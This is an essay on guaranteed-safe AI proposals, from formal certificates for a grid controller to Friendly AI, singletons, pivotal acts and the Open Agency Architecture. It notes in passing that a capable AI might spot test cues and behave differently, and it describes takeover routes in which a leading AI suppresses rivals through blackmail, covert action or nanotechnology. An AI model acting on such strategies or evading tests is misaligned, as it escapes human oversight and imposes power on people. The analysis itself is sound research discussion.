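# How plans for provably safe AI depend on holding back unverified general AI

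## What a safety guarantee covers, and what it leaves outside

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for building AI systems with a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee is a mathematical argument, which outsiders can check, that a particular system will stay within agreed limits or will breach them with no more than a stated probability. The proposals borrow from formal verification, the branch of computer science in which engineers prove that a program or chip meets its specification rather than only testing it. Supporters want a comparable standard for AI that runs critical infrastructure, drives cars or acts with little human supervision.

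A safety guarantee covers one system in one field of use. It does not cover unverified general AI, which is broadly capable AI that someone else builds or runs without a guarantee. The plans therefore depend on restraint, which means some outside way of stopping or limiting those systems, such as a law, control of the hardware they run on, a treaty or a voluntary pause. Whether restraint would be enough depends more on politics than on mathematics.

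The current definition comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which brought several existing research agendas under one name. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, prominent AI researchers who have warned of extinction risk, are among the position paper's seventeen authors. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also lists "guaranteed safety by design". Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, runs a programme on the idea with a budget of £59m (ARIA, *Safeguarded AI*). Dalrymple, the programme's first director, set out its original plan in *Safeguarded AI* (2024).

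### Why testing is not enough

Developers mostly judge the safety of an AI system by testing it. They ask it a finite set of questions and count the bad answers, or they pay skilled users to provoke the worst behaviour they can. These tests can reveal problems, but passing them is much weaker evidence of safety, because users will try things that no tester tried. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways round its safeguards within a day of release.

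A good test record holds only under the conditions of the test. If a self-driving car covers a million miles with no intervention from its test driver, its failure rate on those roads is probably below one per million miles. That estimate may no longer hold once other drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. A sufficiently capable AI system might also recognize cues that it is being tested and behave differently.

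Dalrymple and colleagues prefer a comparison with civil engineering. They want developers of dangerous systems to show in advance that those systems are safe, just as a bridge builder has to show why a bridge will stand. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. A deeper theory of structures later helped bring the failure rate below 0.4% per decade, though better materials and inspection presumably contributed too.

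### The three components

A guaranteed-safe system needs a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and the safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. The verifier provides evidence that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right. In the strongest case, this evidence is a proof certificate, which is a record of a proof that others can check without trusting whoever produced it.

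Formally, the AI system's policy π is a rule that takes the history of observations and actions so far and returns a probability for each possible next action. The world model m takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model, such as the probability that nobody comes to harm. The verifier V computes or estimates that number. A guaranteed-safe AI system is the tuple ⟨π, m, ψ, V⟩, provided that V(π, m) falls in a permissible range, which ought to reflect a collective decision about acceptable risk.

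The world model returns a set of probability distributions because some uncertain outcomes have no known probabilities. An engineer can estimate the probability that an electrical transformer will fail this year, but it is much harder to put probabilities on how millions of households will respond to a new tariff. For the tariff, the model can list the possible responses, and the verifier then checks every one.

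"Guaranteed" can describe weaker assurances than the word suggests. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10, with ad hoc testing at level 1 and a sound upper limit on the probability of failure at level 9. A member of the public who hears that a system is guaranteed safe will probably imagine level 9, but Dalrymple and colleagues say that a strong guarantee needs level 8 or higher. Their definition also allows estimates that only converge on the right answer as computing time grows. Dalrymple was prepared to fund work at level 7, where the search for failures covers every case only in the limit of infinite time.

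### A controller for an electricity grid

ARIA's original plan would have used these parts in a gatekeeper, a system that lets an AI agent act only within verified limits for one application. Dalrymple proposed balancing an electricity grid as one such application. The agent would dispatch power in real time, matching supply to demand and responding to disturbances, which gets harder as renewable supply and storage grow. The example remains a proposal, but most of its components closely resemble existing engineering.

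Engineers would begin with the world model, which describes the generators, lines, batteries and loads, and how power flows shift after each dispatch order. Much of this exists already. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), a tutorial, treats the power-flow solvers that grid planners use today as trusted tools, meaning that their assumptions are explicit and engineers can check their outputs against the constraints of the power system. Weather and human demand are harder to model than the physics, and the model has to allow for wide variation in both. Human experts would then audit the whole model, since every later step depends on it being correct.

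The tutorial lists quantities that a grid engineer would want to bound, including the largest voltage violation, the total energy shortfall and the error in the balance of active power. Dalrymple's specifications turn such quantities into probability claims of the form "if condition A holds at time t₀, then the probability of condition B at time t₁ lies within a certain range." A hypothetical example is that if reserves are above a set level at noon, the chance of a serious voltage violation before one o'clock is below one in ten million. A specification can also be counterfactual. It might limit the probability that the controller injures someone who would have been unharmed had the AI done nothing, which matters for a grid because blackouts also happen without AI.

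Dalrymple's plan uses a frontier model, one of the most capable general AI systems of the day, to search for a proof, and a small, formally verified program to check it. Nobody needs to trust the frontier model, because a bad proof fails the check. But a proof in the ordinary sense may be too hard to find. Ammann concedes in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, that it may not be tractable to find a closed-form proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable.

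Her alternative is a compact mathematical object whose existence implies the property engineers want. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state of the grid a number that is zero at the desired operating point and positive everywhere else. If the number falls along every path the controlled grid can take, the grid must move back towards the operating point after a disturbance, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl. Writing such a function by hand for a grid run by a neural network is hopeless, but engineers can train a second network to represent one, and checking a candidate is much easier than finding it.

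The last piece is the deployment. Suppose a district has installed many rooftop solar panels that the network model does not yet include, and voltages drift away from the model's predictions. A runtime monitor compares the actual and predicted voltages, and when the gap grows too large, it flags the model as unreliable and takes the main controller out of service. The network still needs a controller, just as a moving self-driving car does, so a backup takes over. The backup performs less well but has stronger guarantees across a wider range of situations. Engineers can then correct the model and run the verifier again. Ammann treats the main controller, monitor and backup as one composite system, and the certificate has to cover their joint behaviour.

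Something like the runtime part already exists in research. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026), a learned policy proposes an action, a safety module simulates the grid one step ahead, and the controller executes either the original action or a corrected one. This filter is useful, but simulating one step ahead falls far short of proving a bound on the grid's behavior over a whole afternoon.

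### What the certificate rests on

Everything proved in the grid example is relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for how errors in the model weaken the guarantee. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved the controller safe in the model over n steps. Then the controller will be safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

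A controller that issues orders every five minutes issues 105,120 a year. If ε is one in a million, the formula gives an assurance of about 90% for the year. If ε is one in a hundred thousand, the assurance is still 99.7% for a single day but falls to about 35% for the year. This is one reason to certify a system for a short period and require a new verification before the next. Each renewal gives engineers a chance to find out that the model was wrong, though renewal alone does not improve the yearly figure, because the daily assurances still multiply to the same product.

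It is unclear whether anybody can model the world well enough to support a safety guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That seems right. They add that an AI system would need accurate models to carry out dangerous plans reliably, so accurate models must be possible. This is less convincing, because a guarantee needs accuracy about every path that could end in harm, not just the path a plan follows.

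The certificate also applies to only one deployed system. Ammann notes that a regulator who receives a proof needs good reason to believe it pertains to the system in question. If the operator retrains the network or moves it to a different grid, the old proof no longer applies and the verifier has to start again.

### A second developer

If another company trains a general-purpose AI system and sells access to it without a world model, specification or verifier, the grid's certificate doesn't change. The bound still follows because the grid's controller and world model are the same. But the tuple ⟨π, m, ψ, V⟩ contains only one policy, the grid controller's. The other company's system can appear only in the world model m, as part of the environment that might disturb the grid.

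Most of the harm that the general system could do lies outside m. For example, it might help someone design a pathogen, which the grid certificate does not cover. A certificate for a different machine might help. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A laboratory that owned one would close off that route on its own premises, but the route would stay open at laboratories with ordinary synthesisers.

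The general system might also attack the grid itself. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple observed that power grids now use the internet for connections that once ran over dedicated wires, while general AI makes more people capable of sophisticated attacks. A world model can include an attacker and list what the attacker can and cannot do, and the guarantee then covers attacks within that list. If an attack falls outside the list, the proof is still mathematically valid, but its premises are false and the guarantee no longer holds. The monitor may still detect the attack in time, and the backup may handle it. The specifications in the original ARIA plan were to concentrate on harm "from within the system itself" rather than on outside attacks.

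Competition also gives developers a reason to skip world models and proofs, which cost money. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the cost per system to fall once good specifications and tools exist, because later systems can reuse them. Cheaper verification would be less tempting to skip, but developers could still choose to skip it. Similarly, certificates can help parties who distrust each other confirm that both are keeping an agreement, but only if both have agreed to be checked.

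The position paper concedes early on, in its account of the AI safety problem, that technical solutions are "not sufficient if the solutions are not globally implemented". It then refers readers elsewhere for the politics and returns to the engineering. That is reasonable for a technical paper, but it leaves the protection of everyone outside the certified system to other work.

ARIA has since encountered the same gap in practice. It intended its demonstrations in grids and similar settings to show a much safer way to deploy powerful AI than open-ended chat access. In 2026 it cancelled the planned second round of these projects and moved its main effort to cybersecurity. It said rapid progress had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI, with both civilian and harmful uses, might not be made openly available.

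Planners have considered three ways to protect against unverified AI systems, which the guarantee does not cover. The builders of a safe and powerful AI system could use it to stop rivals from building dangerous ones. Governments could restrain developers through law, control of computing hardware or treaties. Or society could strengthen its infrastructure and other defences enough to withstand harm from unverified systems.

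## 2001–2014: Friendly AI planners expect the first system to stop its rivals

The idea that a safe AI system could stop its rivals is older than any plan for certificates. It comes from Friendly AI, a research programme that Eliezer Yudkowsky started at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit he co-founded in 2000. The institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A Friendly AI would be much smarter than people and reliably act for their good. Yudkowsky did not expect every developer to build one, but he hoped that one success would be enough if it came first.

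Yudkowsky's early papers are mostly about what to build. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) describes the design features and cognitive architecture that a benevolent AI would need. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) is about the goal such an AI should have, which is roughly to work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and then act on that.

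He wanted such an indirect goal partly to give people less reason to fight over the project. If programmers write their own wishes into a very powerful machine, everyone else has a motive to seize it or build a competitor. That motive weakens if the result would be the same whoever did the programming. This helps only with rivals who understand the design and believe the builders, not with those who are merely careless.

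### Strategies that one defector can defeat

Yudkowsky discussed careless rivals in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). He sorted strategies for reducing a global risk by how much cooperation they need. A unanimous strategy fails if a single person or small group defects. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large existing body, such as a national legislature or the United Nations, to cooperate. A local strategy needs only enough will, talent and money in one place to finish a particular task.

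He considered unanimous strategies unworkable and complained that people propose them anyway. Majoritarian strategies sometimes work if their supporters have decades, though history books make the odds look better than they are because they focus on the movements that had an effect. He preferred local strategies because raising a hundred million dollars, though hard, is far easier than changing politics across the world.

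The kind of strategy that can work for AI depends on how much damage one bad system could do and how well good systems could prevent that damage. Yudkowsky considered four combinations of these two factors.

| What an unFriendly AI could do | What Friendly AIs could do | What safety would take |
|---|---|---|
| The first could not cause a global catastrophe | A majority could protect people from a minority of bad systems | Most developers build safely |
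| The first could not cause a global catastrophe | Even one, working with human institutions, could hold off any number of bad systems | One project succeeds |
| The first past some key threshold could wipe out humanity | The first past that threshold could prevent hostile AI from arising or doing harm | One project succeeds before anyone else gets there |
| One could destroy humanity despite every Friendly AI | None could stop researchers from building more | Every developer builds safely, every time |

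The top row resembles civilization before nuclear and biological weapons, when most people cooperated and the rest could do harm but not destroy civilization. Ordinary law would be useful in that world. A legislature could require researchers to publish their safety strategies, or penalize those whose systems caused damage, and it would not matter much if a few researchers evaded the law.

In the bottom row, humanity is doomed. Yudkowsky compared this case to dealing cards from a deck until the ace of clubs eventually turns up. He thought the case unlikely, but he used the same comparison against a proposal that sounds much more practical, to build AI systems that choose not to increase their abilities beyond a fixed point. If these capped systems cannot defeat uncapped ones or prevent people from building them, they make no difference to the final outcome.

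A certified grid controller is a capped system in this sense, so on Yudkowsky's reasoning it would not change the long-run odds. That seems too strong, because the damage one defector can do also depends on how fragile the rest of the world is, while he treated it as a fixed fact about the design of minds. Enough hardened grids, laboratories and computers might move the world from a lower row of the table to a higher one. But they would have to block every route to catastrophe, which would take far more than a few good demonstrations.

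Yudkowsky also would not rely on regulating supercomputers to prevent AI, because laptops eventually match the supercomputers of earlier years. Governments trying to stop nuclear proliferation can focus on plutonium and enriched uranium, which are scarce, but computers were already in watches and dishwashers. He could imagine effective rules for the few extremely expensive machines then considered supercomputers, but he thought the benefit was uncertain and expected AI researchers to fight the idea desperately.

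Another reason he worried about hardware was that progress in chips would help careless builders. Faster computers reduce how much someone needs to understand to build an AI by brute force, and he saw no reason why they should make a Friendly one easier to build. Later advocates of compute governance, which means controlling AI development through the chips and data centres it needs, were more hopeful about hardware.

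### Why a small lead might be enough

Yudkowsky thought the third row was the most likely, so his strategy required the first AI to be Friendly. His case starts from the "intelligence explosion", an idea that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. As Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues recount in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Good proposed that machines might become smart enough to make themselves smarter, spot further improvements as a result, and leave human intelligence far behind.

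Yudkowsky argued that AI could advance suddenly even if AI research moves slowly, and compared it to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built under a Chicago sports ground in 1942. The physicists stacked uranium and graphite one layer at a time. A chain reaction sustains itself only if k, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes, is at least 1. Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th layer and the 57th, and it did. With k at 1.0006, the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes.

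Similarly, if each improvement an AI makes to itself leads on average to 0.9994 more, one improvement yields about 1,700 in total before the process stops. If the average is 1.0006, the expected total has no limit. The builders might notice nothing unusual beforehand, because they would have been adding layers at the same steady pace.

The comparison shows that slow research can still lead to a sudden jump, but not that AI has such a threshold, or that k would stay above 1 once a system had made the easy improvements. Yudkowsky defended planning for a jump partly on grounds of prudence. A bridge that can carry trucks can carry cars, so an AI design that stays safe through a sharp jump should also cope with slow progress. If no jump came, the planners could switch to making most AIs Friendly, whereas a plan designed for slow progress would have no such fallback if a jump did come.

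He described how the front runner might shut out its rivals. It might pass the threshold of self-improvement and reach superintelligence within weeks, before any other project came close. It might be the first to absorb the internet's computing power, deny it to other AIs, and then obstruct rival projects through economic dominance, blackmail or covert action.

The last way needs very little head start. If one AI solves protein folding three days before another and invents molecular nanotechnology (the ability to build machines atom by atom) six hours before it, the leader can use these fast-moving tools to disable the other's research before it matures. Yudkowsky sketched how a fast mind could develop nanotechnology in about a week. It would design proteins, email the DNA sequences to laboratories that synthesize them to order, persuade or pay somebody to mix the contents of the vials, and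 use the resulting primitive machinery to build something better.

He presented the route as his own speculation, and it deserves no more weight than that. AlphaFold, an AI system from DeepMind, largely solved protein structure prediction in 2020, but nanotechnology did not follow within a week. This suggests that getting from one step to the next takes a good deal of hard work, though it doesn't quite refute the route, because AlphaFold is a narrow tool and the route needed a general intelligence that thinks far faster than people.

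### From a lead to a singleton

The planners wanted to stop rival projects altogether because the risk accumulates with each project. Dewey (2015), in *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff*, points out that if every AI project carries some risk of catastrophe, the chance of survival falls exponentially until the period of risk ends. With a 5% risk per project, the chance of surviving twenty projects is about 36%. Running one project well does not change the risk from the next, so somebody has to end the acute risk period, the time during which some actor could still cause a catastrophe by building unsafe AI. Dewey adds that a strategy has to allow for projects that are unable or unwilling to pay for robust control.

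The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the name "singleton" to an arrangement that could end it. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines the term as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

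A singleton could be an AI, a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship. Bostrom also allows for a self-enforcing moral code, if its followers favour one another so strongly that everyone else finds it worthwhile to join. A singleton need not be oppressive or even noticeable. A superintelligent one might guarantee security in the background and let people run their own affairs, with as much variety as a liberal democracy has now.

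All of these can solve global coordination problems, including arms races, so the concept is useful well beyond Friendly AI. A treaty organization strong enough to stop every dangerous AI project would do the same job as Yudkowsky's machine and might need some of the same powers.

Bostrom says the main drawback of a singleton is that if it goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad with it. When one country adopts a ruinous policy, its people can leave, its neighbours can overtake it, and reformers can point to countries that do better. None of this would be possible under a bad singleton, because it would have no neighbours. He also warns that creating a singleton by force, while others still hold significant power, could be costly and dangerous.

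In the 2005 note, Bostrom says that an agency with a decisive lead in AI or nanotechnology could use it to prevent others from catching up. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) develops this idea in detail and defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead, in technology or otherwise, large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. Whether anyone gains such an advantage depends largely on how long the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence takes. In past technological races, the runner-up was typically a few months to a few years behind. If the transition takes days or weeks, the leader will probably finish before the runner-up has started. If it takes months or a few years, either outcome is possible. If it takes decades, many projects will be going through it at the same time.

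The holder of a decisive advantage might not use it. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 but did not take over the world. It proposed international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union refused. Bostrom suggests that a human organization might hold back because of uncertainty about success, internal disagreement, or the losses a takeover would involve, and because most people would not give up everything else for more power. He doubts that these reasons would restrain a superintelligent machine. It could be more certain of success, would have no factions to manage, and might have goals that it could always further with more resources. An AI with a decisive advantage would therefore probably form a singleton, whose character would depend on the AI's goals.

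### What racing does to caution

If the first system decides everything, it matters a great deal how careful its builders were. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a small mathematical model of how careful builders would be.

Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level. When μ is small, teams differ little in capability, so a weaker team can overtake a stronger one by taking fewer precautions.

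A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Start with the case in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and every team has chosen the same s. Each then wins with probability 1/n. If one team raises its safety level by a tiny amount δ, its expected payoff rises by δ/n because its wins are safer. But its chance of winning falls by δ/μ, and each win that it gives up to a rival costs it es. The gain and loss balance when

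s = μ/(ne)

so the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(ne), or zero if μ is at least ne. Take μ = 1 and e = 1. Two teams produce a disaster half the time, and five teams produce one 80% of the time. If enmity falls to one half, the risk with five teams drops to 60%, and two teams take every precaution.

The effect of information on the result surprised Armstrong and his co-authors. If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams are careful and weak ones take more risks, and the equilibrium safety level is c/(1 + (n − 1)e), up to a maximum of 1. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's caution depends only on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. When the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can win by choosing a level just below s − Δ, and it will prefer this to losing whenever s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s. The leader therefore cannot choose a level above Δ/e without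 giving the runner-up a reason to undercut it. In a close race, the leader has to cut corners on safety because it knows its lead is small.

With two teams, μ = 4 and enmity e = 1, the risk of disaster is zero when no team knows any team's strength, about 8% when teams know only their own, and about 23% when they also know each other's. At lower enmity, knowing only their own strength can be riskier than knowing each other's, but in this model knowing neither is never more dangerous. Extra teams also usually raise the risk, with a minor exception when teams know only their own strength and hardly mind losing. An extra team then makes it more likely that the winner is strong enough to take precautions without losing its lead.

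The percentages are not forecasts, and real teams learn about each other as they go. Armstrong and his co-authors also assume, as Friendly AI planners believed, that the first AI ends the contest. The model still helps show the disadvantage a fully cautious team faces. A team at s = 1 beats a reckless rival at s = 0 only if its capability is more than 1 higher, which cannot happen with μ = 1 and happens 28% of the time with μ = 4. World models and proofs are precautions of this kind, and a later two-player game examines when rivals would choose to take them.

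### What had to go right

The Friendly AI plan needed a project with a large lead, a system able to suppress its rivals, and the correct goals on the first attempt. Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued at length about the lead in 2008. MIRI later published their exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

Hanson accepted that AI might speed up growth enormously, but he doubted that one project would keep the gains to itself. The world economy took roughly 900 years to double in the farming era and takes about 15 in the industrial era, yet no single farm or factory outgrew the rest of the world. New methods spread as firms buy parts and ideas from one another, and most of what makes any firm productive comes from outside it. Hanson expected AI to work the same way, with capable systems assembled from many pieces of knowledge that developers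 would trade and copy. A small team with a few clever insights about minds would then gain only a temporary edge, as inventors usually do.

Yudkowsky replied that the farmers and engineers in the historical cases improved their tools and institutions, but had brains much like those of their ancestors. He argued that an AI that rewrites its own thinking also improves its ability to make further improvements, so past growth rates are a poor guide. He pointed to humans and chimpanzees, whose brains differ modestly but whose power over the world differs hugely. He also doubted that early AIs with different designs could easily exchange what they had learned.

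Hanson had the better evidence, and rival developers have so far tended to match each other's systems within months, much as he would have predicted. But Yudkowsky's argument is about what happens past a threshold, and a close race up to that point doesn't rule out a jump beyond it. A large lead seems possible, but too uncertain for a plan to depend on entirely. A private project would also need governments not to intervene, and the essay *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* calls it unlikely that the militaries of powerful countries would let private AI research continue indefinitely.

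To suppress its rivals, a system would have to find and stop every dangerous project on Earth, including secret ones, which requires something close to the powers of a singleton. Its builders would need to be right about the whole world, not just one power grid, and about what people would want on reflection. The more power the system needs to protect everyone else, the more harm a mistake by its builders could do.

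The planners would also have had only one try. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who was arguing against the plan as early as 2004, returned to the subject in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025). In the discussion there, he observes that cryptographers have published security proofs, invited the whole field to attack them, deployed the algorithms widely, and discovered years later that an assumption in the proof was false. A small team working quickly and in secret would have far less protection against the same kind of error, on a much harder problem. Dai also notes that this was already Yudkowsky's second strategy, after he had first planned to build AI as fast as possible in the belief that it would have good values by default.

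One participant in the same discussion replied that experts can, with enough care, build systems that are probably secure, and that a team with a thoroughly checked solution might be right to go ahead if somebody was going to build general AI anyway. Another thought that a large international project would have most of the same faults, and that if its members paused to seek global consent, someone else would build the AI first. The second reply is more troubling because it applies to almost any careful developer. But neither reply answers Dai's question about what legitimate process could have authorized a small group to do this on behalf of everyone, especially a group trying to be fast and secret.

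By 2013 MIRI had become less definite about who would build the system. Luke Muehlhauser, then its director, wrote that Yudkowsky usually spoke of MIRI, or some functional equivalent, creating Friendly AI. The two compromised on new wording for the bylaws, under which MIRI would do research, raise awareness, give advice and, "as necessary", build a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane and stable goals. Muehlhauser hoped building one would not be necessary.

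## 2019–2023: From one controlling system to a jointly built verified one

The Friendly AI planners pictured the first superintelligence as a single agent, a system that pursues its own goals across many kinds of situations. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer who did much of the early theoretical work on nanotechnology, thought they had borrowed this picture from an idealized model of human decision makers. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) started instead from the research and development that produces AI systems and from the tasks those systems perform.

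He called his alternative Comprehensive AI Services. A service does one job within limits on its time and resources, then delivers the result. One service might translate a contract, another design a protein, and a third check the design for mistakes. Improving AI also consists of separate jobs, such as proposing a new architecture, training it and testing the result, so services could do those too. Progress might then become extremely fast without any one system rewriting itself. Together, the services could eventually do everything people want from a superintelligent agent, while people still chose the goals.

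Even if Drexler is right that nobody needs to build the dangerous agent, somebody may build it anyway. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), a blog post written after several conversations with Drexler, treats his ideas as important but is sceptical about many of his conclusions. One reason for doubt is that supervision takes time and effort. Someone who wants to get richer would prefer an agent that earns money with hardly any instructions, and good services make such an agent easier to assemble. Companies now sell agents that work on long tasks with little supervision, so the availability of services has not removed the demand for agents.

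Drexler argued that very capable services could exist before any superintelligent agent does, and that a world that used them to prepare its defences could survive alongside agents that don't share human values. Governments, companies and security teams would then do the job that Yudkowsky had given to one machine. The defenders would need to have the services, and enough time to use them, before a hostile agent appears.

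Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, thought that dividing AI into services only hid the problem. He replied to Drexler that either the separate services would be too weak to matter, or one of them would contain enough general intelligence to raise the whole problem of making it safe. In his view, Drexler was trying to have people and narrow AI services carry out the "pivotal act", MIRI researchers' term for a single large action, taken with the help of AI, that prevents others from building dangerous AI.

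### One act or many

Yudkowsky explained why he thought such an act was necessary in *AGI Ruin* (June 2022), a long list of reasons to expect disaster. GPUs, the chips used to train most AI models, are everywhere, and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He estimated that two years after the leading developer gains the ability to destroy the world, five others will have it too. If the big developers all agree to hold back, smaller ones will still catch up eventually, unless hardware and software progress both stop worldwide. Weak but safe systems would not help either, as he had argued in 2008. He concluded that the first few actors with general AI must use it to stop everyone else.

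His usual example was "burn all GPUs", with nanomachines that hunt down the chips. He chose it as a mild overestimate of the power a pivotal act would take, and because he expected any real one to remain politically unacceptable, but he did not recommend it. He also denied that an AI could produce a plan for a pivotal act that people could check before using it. A smarter system considers options that its operators would never think of, and they cannot trace all the real-world effects of its plan.

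In April 2022, Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, warned against AI companies even intending to carry out pivotal acts. In *Pivotal Outcomes and Pivotal Processes* (June 2022), he agreed that humanity needs a large change of course, but he did not want one company or AI system to impose it. He imagined a much more secure internet, protected by a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters that could shut down any hardware that seemed to be running rogue AI. Critch would call this a pivotal act if one institution forced it on the world, but a pivotal process if many states and companies openly agreed to it and each built and installed its own part.

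Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's racing model supports Critch's worry. A company that plans to shut down all its rivals gives them good reason to see its victory as a disaster, and in the model such enmity leads teams to take fewer precautions. So a plan for a pivotal act, whether announced or only suspected by rivals, could make the race more dangerous long before anyone could carry it out.

Critch offered less on how to get everyone to agree. He acknowledged that a pivotal process would require solving many coordination problems and did not claim that humanity would solve them. Every state where someone might run a rogue system would have to consent to the emitters, which would have to be in place before the first such system started. Yudkowsky was probably right that an agreement to hold back cannot last forever if the technology keeps getting cheaper. But a few years of delay might be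 very valuable if people used them to build something better, which was roughly Dalrymple's idea.

### How the Open Agency Architecture would work

Dalrymple, who posts online as davidad, described his plan in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (December 2022), more than a year before his ARIA thesis replaced it. He wanted an AI system that "helps us ethically end the acute risk period" without creating catastrophic risks of its own. Kolly and Segerie explained the plan at greater length in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (April 2023), which Dalrymple proofread. They trace the architecture's name and many of its ideas to Drexler, and say it is more like an international organization than a unified agent.

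The work would start with a world model on a huge scale. Language models close to general intelligence would turn scientific knowledge into formal models of everything from quantum chemistry upwards, and human experts would check the results line by line. Where the science is unsettled, the model would use a set C of probability distributions, as in the later definition of guaranteed-safe AI, and the guarantee for a policy π would have to hold for all of them:

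P(harm under π) ≤ ε for every P in C

For example, if three accounts of a chemical process put the chance of an explosion at one, two and five in a million, the verifier has to use five in a million. The bound holds in the real world only if C contains an account close enough to the truth.

The coalition's members would next write down what they want in the language of the world model. AI systems would help with the wording, and would also search for scenarios that satisfy every written requirement but that people would hate. Dalrymple did not ask for anything as ambitious as Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. He was looking for a property Q that sits between two others:

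all the principles humanity would endorse on reflection ⇒ Q ⇒ the AI does not kill everyone

Q should be much easier to write down than the first and still strong enough to guarantee the last. Dalrymple's main candidates were rules against the AI crossing certain boundaries, such as the one around a person's body. He told Kolly and Segerie that you don't have to understand music to know that your hearing is safe below 80 decibels. Such rules leave out a lot. They might protect people from violence and pandemics, but an AI probably could not use them to cure cancer, because a tumour grows inside the boundary.

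Developers would then train policies by trial and error inside the world model and use a verified program to search for failures. The search method, branch and bound, divides the possible situations into groups and calculates a guaranteed limit on how badly the policy could do in each. It sets aside the groups whose limit is acceptable, divides the others further, and repeats the calculation. An untrusted AI can suggest which group to divide next, because a poor suggestion wastes computing time but cannot make an unsafe policy pass.

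This answers part of Yudkowsky's objection. Nobody has to foresee every consequence of the AI's plan, because the program checks the plan against a model that people have already reviewed. But the model has to contain all the consequences that matter. A commenter with years of experience in quantum chemistry was dismayed by the suggestion that the proposal "only" needed quantum chemistry and the levels above it. Simulating how atomic nuclei move in a cube one nanometre wide can take days on hundreds of processor cores. The coalition would need far coarser approximations, and good reason to believe that no policy could exploit their inaccuracies.

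Training would produce several policies, each favouring different members' wishes. A bargaining program would calculate how well each member would do under each policy. It would reject any policy if another made someone better off and nobody worse off, and choose a compromise from the rest. The members would then compare the chosen policy with the course the world was already on and decide, perhaps by weighted majority vote, whether to deploy it.

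Once deployed, the top-level policy would set tasks for many narrower agents. Training would penalize any agent that kept running past its deadline, a mechanism Dalrymple called a shutdown timer. He suggested a limit of some decades for the top-level policy, but Kolly and Segerie mention a week. They report that Dalrymple was optimistic about finding rules that would be safe for a few weeks, and they warn that relying on a partial solution for decades could be dangerous.

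Soares's objection to Drexler also applies here, since the planning step needs a great deal of general intelligence. Dalrymple accepted this and relied on the formal specification and the verifier to control that intelligence. He also granted that he was avoiding the central problem, if that problem was building an AI to which humanity could happily defer forever. He saw his plan as a compromise for a world with too little time to solve that problem first.

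### What the system would do, and who would own it

A certificate for a power grid covers only what the grid's controller does. Dalrymple wanted a specification that, if satisfied, would make human survival very likely, so it would have to account for everyone else's AI as well. But for a fixed period after deployment, while the system was building "planetary-scale infrastructure", the specification would count only the effects of the system's own actions. Afterwards, the infrastructure would presumably have to protect people from unverified general AI, because otherwise the acute risk period would not be over.

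Dalrymple described the system as "anti-AGI" and defensive, but he did not specify what the infrastructure would be. Kolly and Segerie leave that to the stakeholders and give "nanobots everywhere or a very persuasive chatbot" as examples. A government might well accept one and go to war over the other. Either could give the coalition enormous power over people who had never joined it. A joint decision would make the plan more legitimate than Yudkowsky's, but one very powerful system would still carry it out. If that system worked as intended, the coalition would be close to a singleton, at least over AI.

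The owner would be a founding coalition of companies and countries. Dalrymple expected different AI companies to be good at different parts of the work, so he thought the programme could be more like the International Space Station, to which many countries contributed, than the Manhattan Project. He acknowledged that somebody would also have to decide who has bargaining power, and suggested citizens' assemblies and elected representatives.

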